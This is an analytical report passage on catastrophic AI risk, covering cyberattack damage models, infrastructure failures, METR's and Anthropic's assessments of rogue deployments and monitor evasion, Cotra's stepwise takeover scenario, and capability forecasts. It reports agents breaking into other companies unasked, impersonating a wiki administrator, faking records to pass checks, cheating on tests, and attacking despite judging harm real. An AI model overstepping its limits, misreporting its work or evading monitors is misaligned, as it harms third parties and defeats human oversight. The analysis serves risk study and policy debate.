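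A simple model shows what persistence involves. Suppose that each day defenders clean a share c of the infected computers, and attackers infect a share r of the clean ones. The infected share settles at

r ÷ (r + c)

If defenders clean 10% of infected computers a day and attackers infect 5% of clean ones, a third of all computers will be infected at any time while both rates hold. If software repairs cut the attackers' rate to 0.1% a day, the infected share falls to about 1%. A botnet therefore persists only if attackers keep finding ways in about as fast as defenders close them. AI could matter most by changing how fast each side does this, but Amodei doesn't estimate either rate.

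Rob T. Lee objects that AI agents need expensive computing, whereas an ordinary botnet runs almost for free on its victims' machines. In the Zero Energy test, which gives a rough price, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, running 700 agents around the clock for a year would cost about $67 million, which a government could afford. Running an agent for each of a million hijacked computers would cost about $96 billion, which no attacker is likely to pay. Lee's objection therefore holds for a botnet with a powerful model behind every machine, but it is much weaker for a few hundred agents that do the difficult work and leave the rest to ordinary software.

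The provider of a hosted model can also cut the attacker off. Lee calls such limits "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", but someone has to notice the attack before the provider can act. OpenAI took nine days to realize that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. And if an attacker can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on private hardware, no provider can cut them off, though they still have to pay for the computing.

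Greg Notch complains that Amodei skips the steps between the concept and the reality. He is right, and the omission matters because Amodei's claim has a date attached. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti replies that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", since thousands of agents making merely adequate decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. Both can be right, because meaningful disruption falls far short of $200 billion.

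The critics have the stronger argument about the "entire internet". The forecast of hundreds of billions in damage is more credible, because compromising a few shared suppliers would be enough and technical skill is improving quickly. But an attack on that scale would also require a person or a swarm of agents that wants to do this much harm. Criminals usually want their victims to stay in business and pay. Governments may fear retaliation, though that did not prevent NotPetya. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test rather than cause widespread damage.

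### When a cyberattack kills

Even a cyberattack that caused $200 billion in losses would not necessarily kill many people. Large numbers of deaths would most likely come from disruption to services that keep people alive, such as electricity, water and hospitals.

*Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the British government's 2026 register gives a cyberattack on a water company a 5% to 25% chance. Such an attack could kill up to 200 people and injure up to 400, and recovery could take several months. An attack on data centres has the same ratings. The government calls this impact "moderate", but 200 deaths is four times California's threshold. An attack that deadly could count as a catastrophe under Californian law if a frontier model carried it out without meaningful human oversight.

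Wider failures are much worse. An earlier edition of the register rated cyberattacks on infrastructure as moderate on average, but treated the collapse of the national electricity system as "catastrophic". According to The Record, that failure would spread to phones, the internet, water, sewage, fuel and gas. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* scenario for electricity includes such a collapse. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government raised its rating for a failure of the water supply to catastrophic in 2026, after further analysis showed much larger effects on other essential services.

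The harm from a blackout depends as much on how long it lasts as on how far it spreads. During the August 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America, about 90 more people than usual died in New York City, or about 11 per million residents, and the power there was out for roughly a day. At the same rate, a one-day blackout across the whole United States would kill about 3,800 people, enough to count as severe harm by OpenAI's definition. The blackout would have to last nearly nine months to kill a million people.

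The real rate wouldn't stay constant. Hospitals and water companies have generators, but many keep only a few days' fuel, and pumping more takes electricity. Once the fuel runs out, deaths could rise very quickly. The 2003 figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the first day or two but not to the third week. A long blackout is also much harder to cause than a short one, because engineers start repairs at once.

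Past attacks show how much people can do by hand when computer systems fail. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Technicians restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and working the switches themselves. After NotPetya, Maersk reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days, while its staff kept about 80% of its shipping volume moving. Jaguar Land Rover had no manual fallback when it was attacked, and its factories stopped production for weeks.

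Staff can run equipment manually only if it is intact and they still know how. Some heavy electrical equipment takes more than a year to replace, so physical damage is far more dangerous than computers that stop working. In finance, the equivalent is losing the records. A bank that can restore its records from a clean copy would suffer a severe but short disruption. If the copies were gone too, people might not know who owned what, and confidence in money could take years to recover.

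Lasting collapse would therefore require damage to several of these systems at once, over a large area, faster than people could repair it or work around it. Zero Energy tested only the takeover of one company's office network. Cooling Tower is closer, and Mythos Preview's three successes in the spring are a reason for concern, but one simulated plant is far from a national grid with engineers on duty. Current models may well be able to help with an attack that kills dozens of people, but there is no public evidence that they could cause one that kills millions.

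### Whether defenders can keep up

The same skills help defenders, who have had a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, along with up to $100 million in credits. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks.

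Some of that surge reflects the extra spending. The maintainers of curl, a small program built into a huge number of devices, had already checked it with other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. This suggests that well-maintained software can run short of easy flaws. Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found in its Firefox browser, argues that defects are finite and that defenders can eventually remove them.

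Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, is less optimistic about the near future. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), he argues that the situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. Attackers and defenders have similar tools, so attackers will often find the same flaws before a repair reaches everyone who needs it. Mozilla had early access to the model, but most organizations did not. Rescorla would first protect critical systems such as hospitals, power and water, along with widely used free software that no large company maintains. AI could also rewrite old programs in safer languages, though engineers would then have to trust a lot of new code that nobody had properly reviewed.

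Many organizations have a more mundane problem, which Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, blames on "tech on the cheap". To save money, they put off upgrades and keep running equipment that its maker no longer supports. He thinks AI lets people find and exploit these long-tolerated weaknesses at an enormous scale, though it hasn't created new kinds of attack. His agency thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware against British power stations, airports or hospitals by 2028, as Poireault (2026) reported in *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The government is spending £70 million on a centre to track weaknesses in real time and £40 million on a unit to deal with uncontrolled AI agents.

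After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organizations to reassess their defences immediately. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one with GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber skills will become available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027. A hospital that takes a year to replace an old system would still be running it then.

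## Could current models escape human control for good?

Breaking into a computer network is usually easier than holding on to it once the owners want it back. The cyber tests described so far measured the break-in, and nobody on the other side was trying to throw the model out. People who fear an AI "takeover" have in mind something much longer, at the end of which AI systems control so much that nobody can stop them. It involves at least five steps, and an agent that is good at one may be hopeless at the next:

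1. Start a rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. This takes some hacking skill, or careless owners.
2. Keep it hidden. The agents need stealth and a good idea of what investigators will look for.
3. Survive a serious effort to remove it. The agents need footholds that the owners can't find or can't afford to shut off.
4. Gain resources, above all enough computing power to matter.
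5. Overpower human institutions, including governments that have police, armies and control of the electricity supply.

The order of the steps can vary. For instance, if companies and governments had already handed most of their work to AI, agents might have nothing to hide. But each step is a separate claim, and evidence for one is at most weak evidence for the others.

### A checklist from 2024

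*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) was one of the first detailed studies of the question, and it is already dated. It compares the characteristics that earlier writers thought a takeover would require with what models of GPT-4's generation could do. It covers two kinds of scenario. In one, a single system rapidly makes itself far more capable and seizes control. In the other, people gradually entrust the economy to many connected systems until they can no longer take it back.

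His list has six abilities, based on a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, plus dangerous goals. He expressed the risk as a product:

risk of takeover catastrophe = chance that the system can take over × chance of a catastrophe if it can

The six abilities determine the first factor, and the system's goals determine most of the second. A system with a 1% chance of being able to take over, and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it could, would pose a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. Baum gave no figures of his own, but he judged the first factor to be "low—perhaps very low" for the models of the time. He would not call it zero, because models might have undiscovered abilities or be hiding some, and because nobody knows exactly what a takeover requires.

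| Characteristic | Baum's finding in 2024 | What has appeared since |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing its own intelligence | Only in narrow fields | Models do significant engineering work at AI companies, under human direction |
| Strategizing | Poor, and arguably the most important gap | Hundreds of agents have planned and shared out work for days, not always wisely |
| Social manipulation | Substantial promise | Agents have invented identities and posed as a website's administrator |
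| Hacking | Useful to human hackers, but not able to act alone | Agents have broken into real companies when nobody had asked them to |
| Technology research | A tool for human scientists | Agents can finish software projects that would take experts weeks |
| Economic productivity | Substantial promise, but doubtful business models | AI companies rely on agents for much of their own work |
| Dangerous goals | Unclear | Agents have overstepped to finish tasks, with no known grab for lasting power outside artificial tests as of mid-2026 |

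Hacking has changed the most, but planning has also improved a lot. Baum's example of GPT-4's weakness was its failure to write sentences that still make sense with their words in reverse order. It offered "We need both to survive". Two years later, agents were coordinating an attack on another company. Their strategy was still poor in one respect, since they spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist.

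The administrator's name comes from the takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, thinks calling software "rogue" unhelpfully treats it as a person, but still finds the impersonation worrying. Both views are reasonable, because an administrator's name can mislead people whatever the software's inner life is like.

These changes are warning signs by Baum's standard. He advised monitoring these characteristics and thought that significant growth in them could justify stronger measures, such as halting development until the danger was resolved. He also suspected that deep learning, the method behind language models, had fundamental limits that would prevent it from producing systems capable of takeover. Hacking and planning have since improved within deep learning, so his suspicion is less convincing than it was.

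However, a checklist is better for identifying which abilities a model lacks than for judging whether it has enough to escape control. "Hacking" covers both breaking into a small company and seizing a national power grid, and Baum warned that his characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient. Even if a model had all seven to some degree, a competent security team could still stop it within a week.

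### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addressed the narrower question of whether the agents working inside a leading AI company could start a rogue deployment there, and how hard it would be to remove.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR then sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

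To assess means, METR tested agents on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. On a benchmark that involved recreating complex programs without seeing their source code, they succeeded with some that would take a person weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

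That weakness matters a great deal for the later steps. An agent breaking into a computer quickly finds out whether an attempt worked and can try again, but an agent that is hiding may not learn that investigators have noticed it until they switch it off.

To assess motive, METR collected incidents from companies' public safety documents and private reports, and from cheating in its own tests. It graded each incident by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond its instructions and how much it had done to conceal this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or to look as if they had. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

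A collection like this shows that agents sometimes do these things but doesn't measure how often. It is also evidence of only part of the motive a takeover would require. An agent trying to pass a test may start other agents without permission if that helps, but it has little reason to keep them running after the test ends.

To assess opportunity, METR looked at how well the companies would catch an attempt. The best models could not reason at length without writing it down, so monitoring what they wrote was likely to work. The companies' monitoring had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.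 METR concluded that the models of the time would find it very hard to beat the monitors, because they planned in writing.

METR found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also found that they could not have hidden one of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR was judging what the agents could do, and did not find an actual rogue deployment.

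The International AI Safety Report's conclusion in February 2026 sounds more reassuring. The panel found that current systems can't end human control, though they are improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. This is compatible with METR's view because METR thought agents might begin to escape human control, while the panel thought they could not make that escape permanent.

METR acknowledged that any company could have dropped out without the public knowing, and that all of them could remove private information. It also said it held back some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. No company could veto the report, but these limits were still more likely to make the companies look better than worse, so the reassuring half of the verdict deserves a little more caution than the worrying half.

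METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Events before then were a rough test of its conclusion.

### What July added

The attack on Hugging Face began about four months after METR's assessment period ended. It wasn't strictly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents and knew they were running. But OpenAI didn't know what the agents were doing, so the distinction made little practical difference while nobody was checking.

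The agents were excellent at breaking in and made little effort to hide from people, which fitted METR's description. They faked records for the imaginary check but did not alter their written reasoning. In *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Cotra explains that the investigators could read the agents thinking about the fakes before making them. This supports METR's view that written reasoning is the best place to look.

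But OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had attacked another company. METR's limit applied to agents facing an *active investigation*, and for most of that time nobody at OpenAI was investigating, so the agents didn't need much stealth. Companies can't investigate everything all the time, so in ordinary weeks they are less safe than METR's finding might suggest.

The evidence on survival is weaker. Agents rebuilt message boards and reused keys, but this apparent persistence was possible largely because OpenAI restarted its tests. There is no sign that any agent could stop OpenAI from shutting down the model family responsible once the company had understood the problem and decided to do so.

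### Would a company notice?

Anthropic has published three ratings this year of the risk from misaligned behaviour by its models. In February, it rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as still very low, but higher than before. By August, the rating had risen to "low". The company attributed the change to its models' recent break-ins, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

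The August assessment covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. Anthropic considered eight ways in which a model might cause a catastrophe from inside an organization. They include sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and influencing decisions in major governments. Two others are forms of escape, in which a model either copies its weights to outside computers and runs there or keeps a rogue deployment going inside the company.

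Anthropic's central claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight in secret. Much of the rest depends on it, because the company treats the absence of observed plots as evidence that there are none. It adds an argument about numbers. A model with harmful aims would probably act on them more than once, and some of those attempts would happen where the company was watching. If staff have a chance d of detecting each attempt, their chance of detecting at least one of n attempts is

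1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If staff have a 20% chance of detecting each escape attempt, they would detect at least one of ten attempts about 89% of the time. So even mediocre monitoring can work well against a model that keeps trying.

The formula assumes the attempts are independent. If monitoring has a blind spot and all ten attempts fall within it, staff may be no more likely to notice ten than one. Staff also have to understand what they have detected and act on it, as the June alarm at OpenAI showed.

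In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that current models probably lack strong covert abilities but doubts that Anthropic would notice if such abilities emerged. The company discovered its models' earlier break-ins only in a review prompted by OpenAI's troubles. He also rejects the claim that Anthropic could probably limit the damage after a model copied itself out. He objects to treating a list of eight dangers as complete, since a company will have better answers to the dangers it has thought of.

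His objection about noticing is the most damaging, because it rests on a real event. Anthropic has since searched much more thoroughly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search had overlooked some test runs, and that one of them contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

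That is good evidence that severe break-ins of this kind are rare at Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about rogue deployments, because one that stayed inside the company might never use the internet and so might not be flagged. Anthropic also relied on one of its own models to judge the others.

The incidents do provide some evidence about motive. Anthropic describes its models' actions as misaligned but narrow, since they never stopped trying to solve the exercise. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. A model with a narrow aim can therefore still harm people, but pursuing that aim is very different from trying to escape human control.

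Outsiders can now check such claims more closely than before. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing from it. In October, the company gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

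METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive private data and agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research, which is set at a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic had concluded, with less confidence than before, that they had not. The disagreement matters for control because staff who hand over more of their research to models have fewer chances to see what the models are doing.

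All of these assessments cover only models from July or earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are considerably more capable, so a "low" rating for Mythos 5 doesn't necessarily apply to them.

### Was July "more than 50% of the way"?

In her essay on the Hugging Face attack, Ajeya Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was measuring from the typical cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test to make it pass. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted many of them.

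She measured the jump by how many agents cooperate, how ambitious and long-lasting their aims are, and how much they deceive. She thinks another jump of the same size could make agents try very hard to maintain a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company.

Some readers took her to mean that a takeover might be six months away. On August 30, she clarified that she expects the best agents will probably be *capable* of establishing such a deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. This goes further than METR's finding about small deployments in the spring, because the deployment she describes would be hidden and hard to remove. Her forecast is still about the early steps toward a takeover, not the takeover itself.

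One reader asked how a takeover would physically happen. The possibilities included advanced nanotechnology, a robot coup, a biological weapon, nuclear threats, and an industrial base that AI systems built for themselves. The reader thought most of these would not be available within six months. That is surely right, because computers need power stations, chip factories and repair crews, and people run nearly all of them.

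In Cotra's scenario, the agents need none of this at the start, because the AI company would supply what they lacked. She imagines a hidden deployment that weakens the company's security and monitoring. The company doesn't notice and keeps buying computers and training better models. The agents recruit the new models and try to make them loyal to the group. As staff hand over more of their work, the agents come to control the company and the development of its future systems. By then, governments and armies may depend entirely on those systems, and the agents could seize power by force.

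This is a serious answer to the question about robots and factories, because people would have built everything the agents needed. It also explains why she worries so much about the early steps. Once agents control the monitoring, people may never get another warning as clear as July's.

But her chain depends on several things that were not seen in July. The agents would have to care about something beyond their current task. In July they gave up their own chances for the group, which is a step in that direction, but the group's purpose was still to pass a test. Newer models would also have to join in. The closest precedent is that agents running on a newer model built on what earlier agents had left behind, though they appear to have used it for their own tests. And the company would have to notice nothing for months or years while the deployment grew, even though its staff had good reason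 after July to look for such behavior.

The 50% figure is a rough impression of how far agents have come, not the probability that they will succeed. Suppose a takeover takes six stages and agents have completed three. They are halfway by count, but if each remaining stage has an independent 1-in-10 chance of success, the chance of completing all three is 1 in 1,000. As with the stages of extinction, the real chances would be linked, so the true figure could be much higher.

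Cotra's scale also measures how badly agents behave but leaves out how much power they have. Between January and July, agents' behavior changed enormously, while their power went from almost nothing to a few days' access to parts of two companies' systems.

### From one company to the world

A rogue deployment becomes harder to hide as it gains resources. Suppose a company runs a million agents at a time, and 1,000 of them are rogue. They use 0.1% of the computing power, which staff might put down to a forgotten project. If the deployment grew to 100,000 agents, it would use 10%, and someone would probably ask where the capacity had gone even if every monitor had failed. METR's distinction between a small deployment and a robust one is important because a small deployment is easier to hide but can do less.

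Agents could try to avoid the trade-off by moving elsewhere, but they would need a copy of the model's weights and somewhere to run it. In July, the models stayed on OpenAI's machines. A stolen copy would be much harder to deal with, because no single company could turn it off. But it would need steady access to expensive hardware, and agents that couldn't pay would have to steal computing power from owners who might notice.

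There is no public evidence that current models could get through this stage against serious opposition. No relevant test exists for whether a model could overpower a government. A state that knew about the danger could seize a data centre or cut its power, and nothing suggests that today's agents could prevent that.

The disruption might keep a government from switching the models off. If its tax office, hospitals and air defences all ran on one company's models, ministers might hesitate for days and hope that a partial repair would be enough. Baum's gradual scenario and the last part of Cotra's chain both rely on this kind of dependence. Officials and managers would create it through decisions made over many years, so even a perfect test of a model's abilities could not show how close it is.

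## Does fast progress put catastrophe near even if today's models fall short?

Tests of AI models can go out of date within months, as AISI found with its Zero Energy range. If a model falls just short of a dangerous ability today, that offers little reassurance, because a better one may be released a few months later.

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The model may work much faster.

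### Ten times longer in a year

Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continues, the horizon in t months will be

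27 × 2^(t/3.6) hours

In six months it would be 3.2 times as long, or about two working weeks. In twelve months it would be ten times as long, or nearly seven working weeks.

The doubling time depends on the years measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about seven months for the whole period since 2019, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At the seven-month rate, the horizon would grow only 1.8-fold in six months and 3.3-fold in twelve. The doubling time also depends on the tasks used. METR's previous set gave 165 days since 2023, not 131.

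The horizons are less certain than the pace. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would move a forecast by only about four months, so errors in the pace matter more than errors in the horizons.

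Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how hard the horizon estimates are to interpret. In January she guessed that the best horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of 2026. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but it comes from harder tasks, so it doesn't settle whether that guess was right.

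### Why hours don't convert into harm

A tenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't mean a tenfold increase in danger, or even in the difficulty of the tasks AI can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

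The tasks are also unlike most of what a catastrophe would require. They come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, and nobody is trying to stop the model. Critics have long called the tasks unrealistic, and this is the first objection in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. A model's ability to complete longer software tasks wouldn't give anyone a laboratory or the skill to use it.

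The 50% success rate can overstate or understate a model's ability to carry out an attack. If an attack has five stages and a model completes each half the time, its chance of completing all five in one go is about 3%. If it can try each stage up to five times without being detected, its chance rises to about 85%. If the first failure alerts a defender who shuts it out, the chance stays at 3%. The model's horizon is the same in both cases, but only in the first can it retry after a failure.

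Even forecasters who have relied on time horizons struggle to interpret them. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it was unclear what horizon an AI would need before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. If time horizons on software tasks don't clearly show when AI could do a programmer's job, they are an even less clear guide to how many deaths or how much financial damage it could cause.

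### The case that little time is left

People who expect trouble soon cite time horizons, but they worry mainly about recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In September, the first part of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks lasting up to a few days under human direction. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

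The most influential evidence that the loop is already working is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

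Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz, who accepts the conclusion, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is clear only when one includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

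Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its timelines. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development substantially. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

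They reached these dates in several ways. Extending recent gains in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending staff members' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. These methods are less independent than they look, since several use information from the same company, and the METR report was the biggest influence on the new forecast.

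The group's model had also not predicted the result. METR's estimate implies that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. The forecasters took this mainly as evidence that their model underestimated the pace of progress, but it is also a reason to doubt METR's estimate, especially given its wide range. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Repeated revisions in one direction may mean that the forecasters were too cautious, but they don't show that the latest date is right.

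The answer depends mostly on whether the acceleration continues. Suppose a dangerous ability is 24 months away at the old pace. If progress holds steady at double that pace, the ability is 12 months away. If the pace starts at double and keeps rising, doubling every six months, it is about seven and a half months away. If a shortage of computing power returns progress to the old pace after six months at double the pace, it is 18 months away.

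Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that the argument often treats as one. He now thinks it considerably more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but he changed his mind only moderately about whether progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A doubling of the pace rules out the view that computing power was already a severe bottleneck, but it could still become one later.

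In his essays on "pacing", Amodei argues that the short margin is a reason to slow down. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he says, an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. His September plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, then moves to limits agreed on by companies in democracies, and then to coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, he proposed laws that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", but he still rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable.

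Limits on every company could also help Anthropic keep its lead. But the AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial slowdown. If people adopt his proposals, those dates may pass uneventfully, and that would not show that the danger was imaginary.

### Why the remaining distance is hard to read

Ideally, testers would measure how far a model is from a dangerous ability and how fast it is approaching. Both are hard to estimate once a model solves nearly every task in a test, because the estimate then depends on the few tasks left. The estimate for the model that surprised Cotra had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, models would take about 13 months to progress from the low end of that range to the high end. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR has since added harder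 tasks, but each change makes it harder to compare new results with old ones.

A task that every model fails has the opposite problem, because a model that is nearly good enough scores the same zero as a hopeless one. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are evidence that judgment lags behind coding, and an agent would need judgment to stay hidden or outwit a government. But we can't tell from scores of zero how long the lag will last, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

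Models may also recognize that they are being tested. A model could then behave better than usual, which would make its good behaviour weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, or it could deliberately hide an ability. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an early check of GPT-5's written reasoning. METR thought it unlikely that the model was strategically underperforming, but found many cases of cheating. Hiding an ability lowers a score and undetected cheating raises it, so testers can't correct for both by adding a safety margin. The check also depends on models continuing to write down their reasoning.

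### The case for a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control.

Their argument has three parts. First, a very capable system can do little without access to money, machines and authority, and people can limit its access, monitor it and build in ways to stop it. Second, adoption is slow even when invention is fast. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals and power companies have good reasons to adopt new technology even more slowly. Third, societies can limit damage without controlling every model. For instance, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine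 wrote it.

The essay also warned that test scores exaggerate usefulness in real work, and recent evidence supports this. In November, the second part of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well agents did in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

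Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger claim using OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google. His ratios imply that agents complete tasks of about 12 minutes 80% of the time at OpenAI, and tasks of about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long for the same models. He thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

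The size of the gap depends partly on the 80% standard. If 15% of the tasks staff assign are impossible or badly described, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon is probably a few hours at most, and METR's 27 hours is roughly ten times as long. At METR's pace, a tenfold gap would close in one year and a 33-fold gap in about a year and a half.

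Naam's claim about slower growth therefore matters more than his claim about the level. If he is right about growth, the dates in the AI Futures Project's forecast are much too early. But four months is only long enough for about one doubling on METR's trend. Staff may also give agents harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic, and reasonably complains that a company warning of rapid acceleration should publish more of its evidence.

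Some sceptics have doubted language models themselves. In 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that small errors would defeat them on long tasks. If each word has a chance e of taking an answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n words is right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of making no errors is 37% over 1,000 words and almost zero over 10,000. The formula is correct, but agents can run a program, read the error message and fix the mistake, so they can now recover from many errors. The rise in time horizons is strong evidence against the argument that accumulating errors limit models in general. The argument still has some force where a model can't tell that it has made a mistake, as with a poor research plan.

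Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about resilience has held up fairly well, since Hugging Face and Mozilla both used AI successfully in defence. Their claim about power has held up less well. They argued that people would not give an AI system control over anything important until it had proved reliable in less important settings, but in July, OpenAI's agents took control of another company's servers without anyone giving it to them. The essay also sensibly recommended monitoring and limited access as safeguards, but both failed at OpenAI.

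### Adoption or access

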